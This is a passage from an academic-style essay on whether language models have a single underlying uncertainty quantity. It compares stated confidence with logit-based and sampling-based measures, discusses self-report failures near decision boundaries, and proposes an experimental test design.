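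One reading of weak agreement is that there is no stable quantity apart from the elicitation. Asking for a confidence score would then produce a value rather than reveal an existing one. Pawitan and Holmes have evidence for this reading. When they asked Mistral Large 2 to think again carefully about its answers to the causal questions, it kept 13% of them. It kept 98% when they first asked for a confidence score and then described the double-check as routine. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 39% and 65%.

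But the prompt may only have changed how much confidence the model needed to keep an answer. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence ranking was the same under both prompts, nearly all of the 39% of answers kept under one would also be among the 65% kept under the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, only about 25% of answers would be kept under both. The overlap between the kept answers is therefore more informative than the change in the totals. Overconfidence is also weak evidence against a single quantity, because it needn't affect how questions rank by confidence.

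In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether a model can read its confidence from an internal state or has to explore possible answers first. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. Semantic entropy from ten short answers reached 0.88. They conclude that the model has no latent uncertainty it can access, so it must sample alternative answers.

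On fact-retrieval questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so better answers don't fully explain the rise. But the initial AUROC was already above chance, so the model had some usable information before it reasoned. Reasoning may also have helped it express information that its hidden states already contained, which an experiment on outputs alone can't rule out. Gemma's hidden states predicted its later stated confidence even before the prompt asked for it.

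Podolak and Verma also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, estimate the uncertainty from the written reasoning alone. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its estimates detected errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851), and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.57. If the scores were related only through correctness, the correlation would have been at most about 0.36, so the text does contain part of what determines stated confidence. But the similar AUROCs don't show that the text contains nearly all of it, and a correlation of 0.57 leaves much of the variation in stated confidence unexplained.

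*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) counts against the strongest version of the claim that there is no single quantity. It tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models and found that most gave stable estimates when the wording changed but the meaning did not. The same methods often failed to respond when the meaning of the answer changed. The stable estimates may therefore reflect a judgement about the question more than about a particular answer.

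Asking a model for its confidence can disrupt the task. When Cacioli asked for confidence in categories instead of numbers, accuracy fell below 5% in six of seven models. A weak correlation between the two formats would then provide little evidence about whether the models had a stable level of confidence in normal use.

The margin, the entropy and the top probability are different summaries of the same output distribution. Each is calculated exactly, so they can rank questions differently without any measurement error. Asking which one is the model's uncertainty may be like asking whether the mean or the median is a country's real income. Each is right for some purposes, and knowing more about the country wouldn't settle the question.

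Someone could still combine the measures into an index and call it uncertainty. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes reflective latent variables, which cause scores on intelligence tests, from formative ones, which are a consequence of the scores. An uncertainty index would be formative, so even if it helped predict errors, that wouldn't show that anything inside the model corresponds to it.

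This reading fits logit-based and sampling-based measures well, but it fits stated confidence less well. With only two options, all the summaries rank questions identically, so stated confidence should follow them closely if it is another summary. Even on a two-option task where agreement was unusually good, the larger Qwen2.5 model's stated confidence correlated at only 0.58 with the top probability.

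The same reading need not apply to all four kinds of measure. Token probabilities and sampled answers may summarise one distribution, while stated confidence depends partly on a separate evaluation and partly on the prompt.

### Claims about failure near a boundary

Based on Williamson's margin-for-error principle, researchers could sort questions by their distance from a boundary and check whether a model's self-reports get worse as the distance shrinks. If different questions count as close under different measures of distance, the result depends on which measure the researchers choose.

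For example, by the margin, a question with two nearly tied answers is closer to a boundary than a question with one favourite and three weaker rivals, but entropy can reverse that order. When it does, a model that misreports its confidence only on the second question is failing far from the boundary according to the margin and close to it according to entropy.

Suppose self-reports are wrong on 40% of the questions in the half with smaller margins and on 10% of the rest. Another researcher splits the same questions in half by semantic entropy, which correlates with the margin at 0.3. If the scores are normally distributed and entropy has no effect of its own, the error rates in the two halves will be about 28% and 22%. With 100 questions in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the researcher would probably report no effect.

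Suppose two researchers use different uncertainty measures to define distance from a boundary, and one finds that self-reports fail near it while the other finds that they don't. Neither would have made a mistake, but each result would be specific to the measure used unless it also held under another reasonable one. If the measures are noisy readings of one quantity, averaging them should make the effect clearer. If they are different summaries and no further fact settles which one is the uncertainty, there is no correct distance to find, and researchers have to state which one they used.

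Even a robust result can be trivial. Suppose a model always predicts that its answer would stay the same if someone reworded the question. It will be wrong only when the answer changes, which mostly happens near the boundary between answers. Its errors will therefore cluster near that boundary, even though its predictions contain no information.

### A proposed test

No source discussed here tests self-reports with both the boundary and the distance fixed in advance, so the following design is only a proposal:

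1. **Choose the boundary.** Use questions with two single-letter options and an open-weight model. After each answer, ask whether the model would give the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The boundary is the point at which the chosen option has a probability of 0.9, so the correct reply follows directly from the token probabilities.
2. **Choose the distance.** Use the difference between the chosen option's log-odds and 2.20, the log-odds of 0.9. Fix the prompt, the order of the options and a temperature of 1.
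3. **Choose an alternative.** Before seeing any results, name a second distance from the same boundary, such as the smallest change in the hidden state at one layer that moves the probability across 0.9.
4. **State the expected result.** If the report is a noisy reading of the log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, it should be wrong 50% of the time at the boundary, 16% at a distance of 1 and 2% at a distance of 2, on both sides.
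5. **Intervene.** On some questions, move the hidden state across the boundary without changing the text, and check whether the report changes too.

Replies can be wrong on either side of this boundary, so the errors would reveal whether a model always says yes. Such a model would be wrong on every question below 0.9, however far below, and on none above it. A peak in errors around 0.9 would instead suggest that the reports follow the answer's probability, but imprecisely. With 1,000 questions split evenly into ten bands by distance from 0.9, the standard error of each band's error rate would be at most 5 percentage points.

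If the peak appears with both distances, the claim that self-reports fail near this boundary no longer depends on which one is used. If it appears with only one, researchers should name that distance when they make the claim. A test with two options is the most favourable case for a single distance, so researchers should repeat it with four options, where the margin can be small or large at the same top probability.
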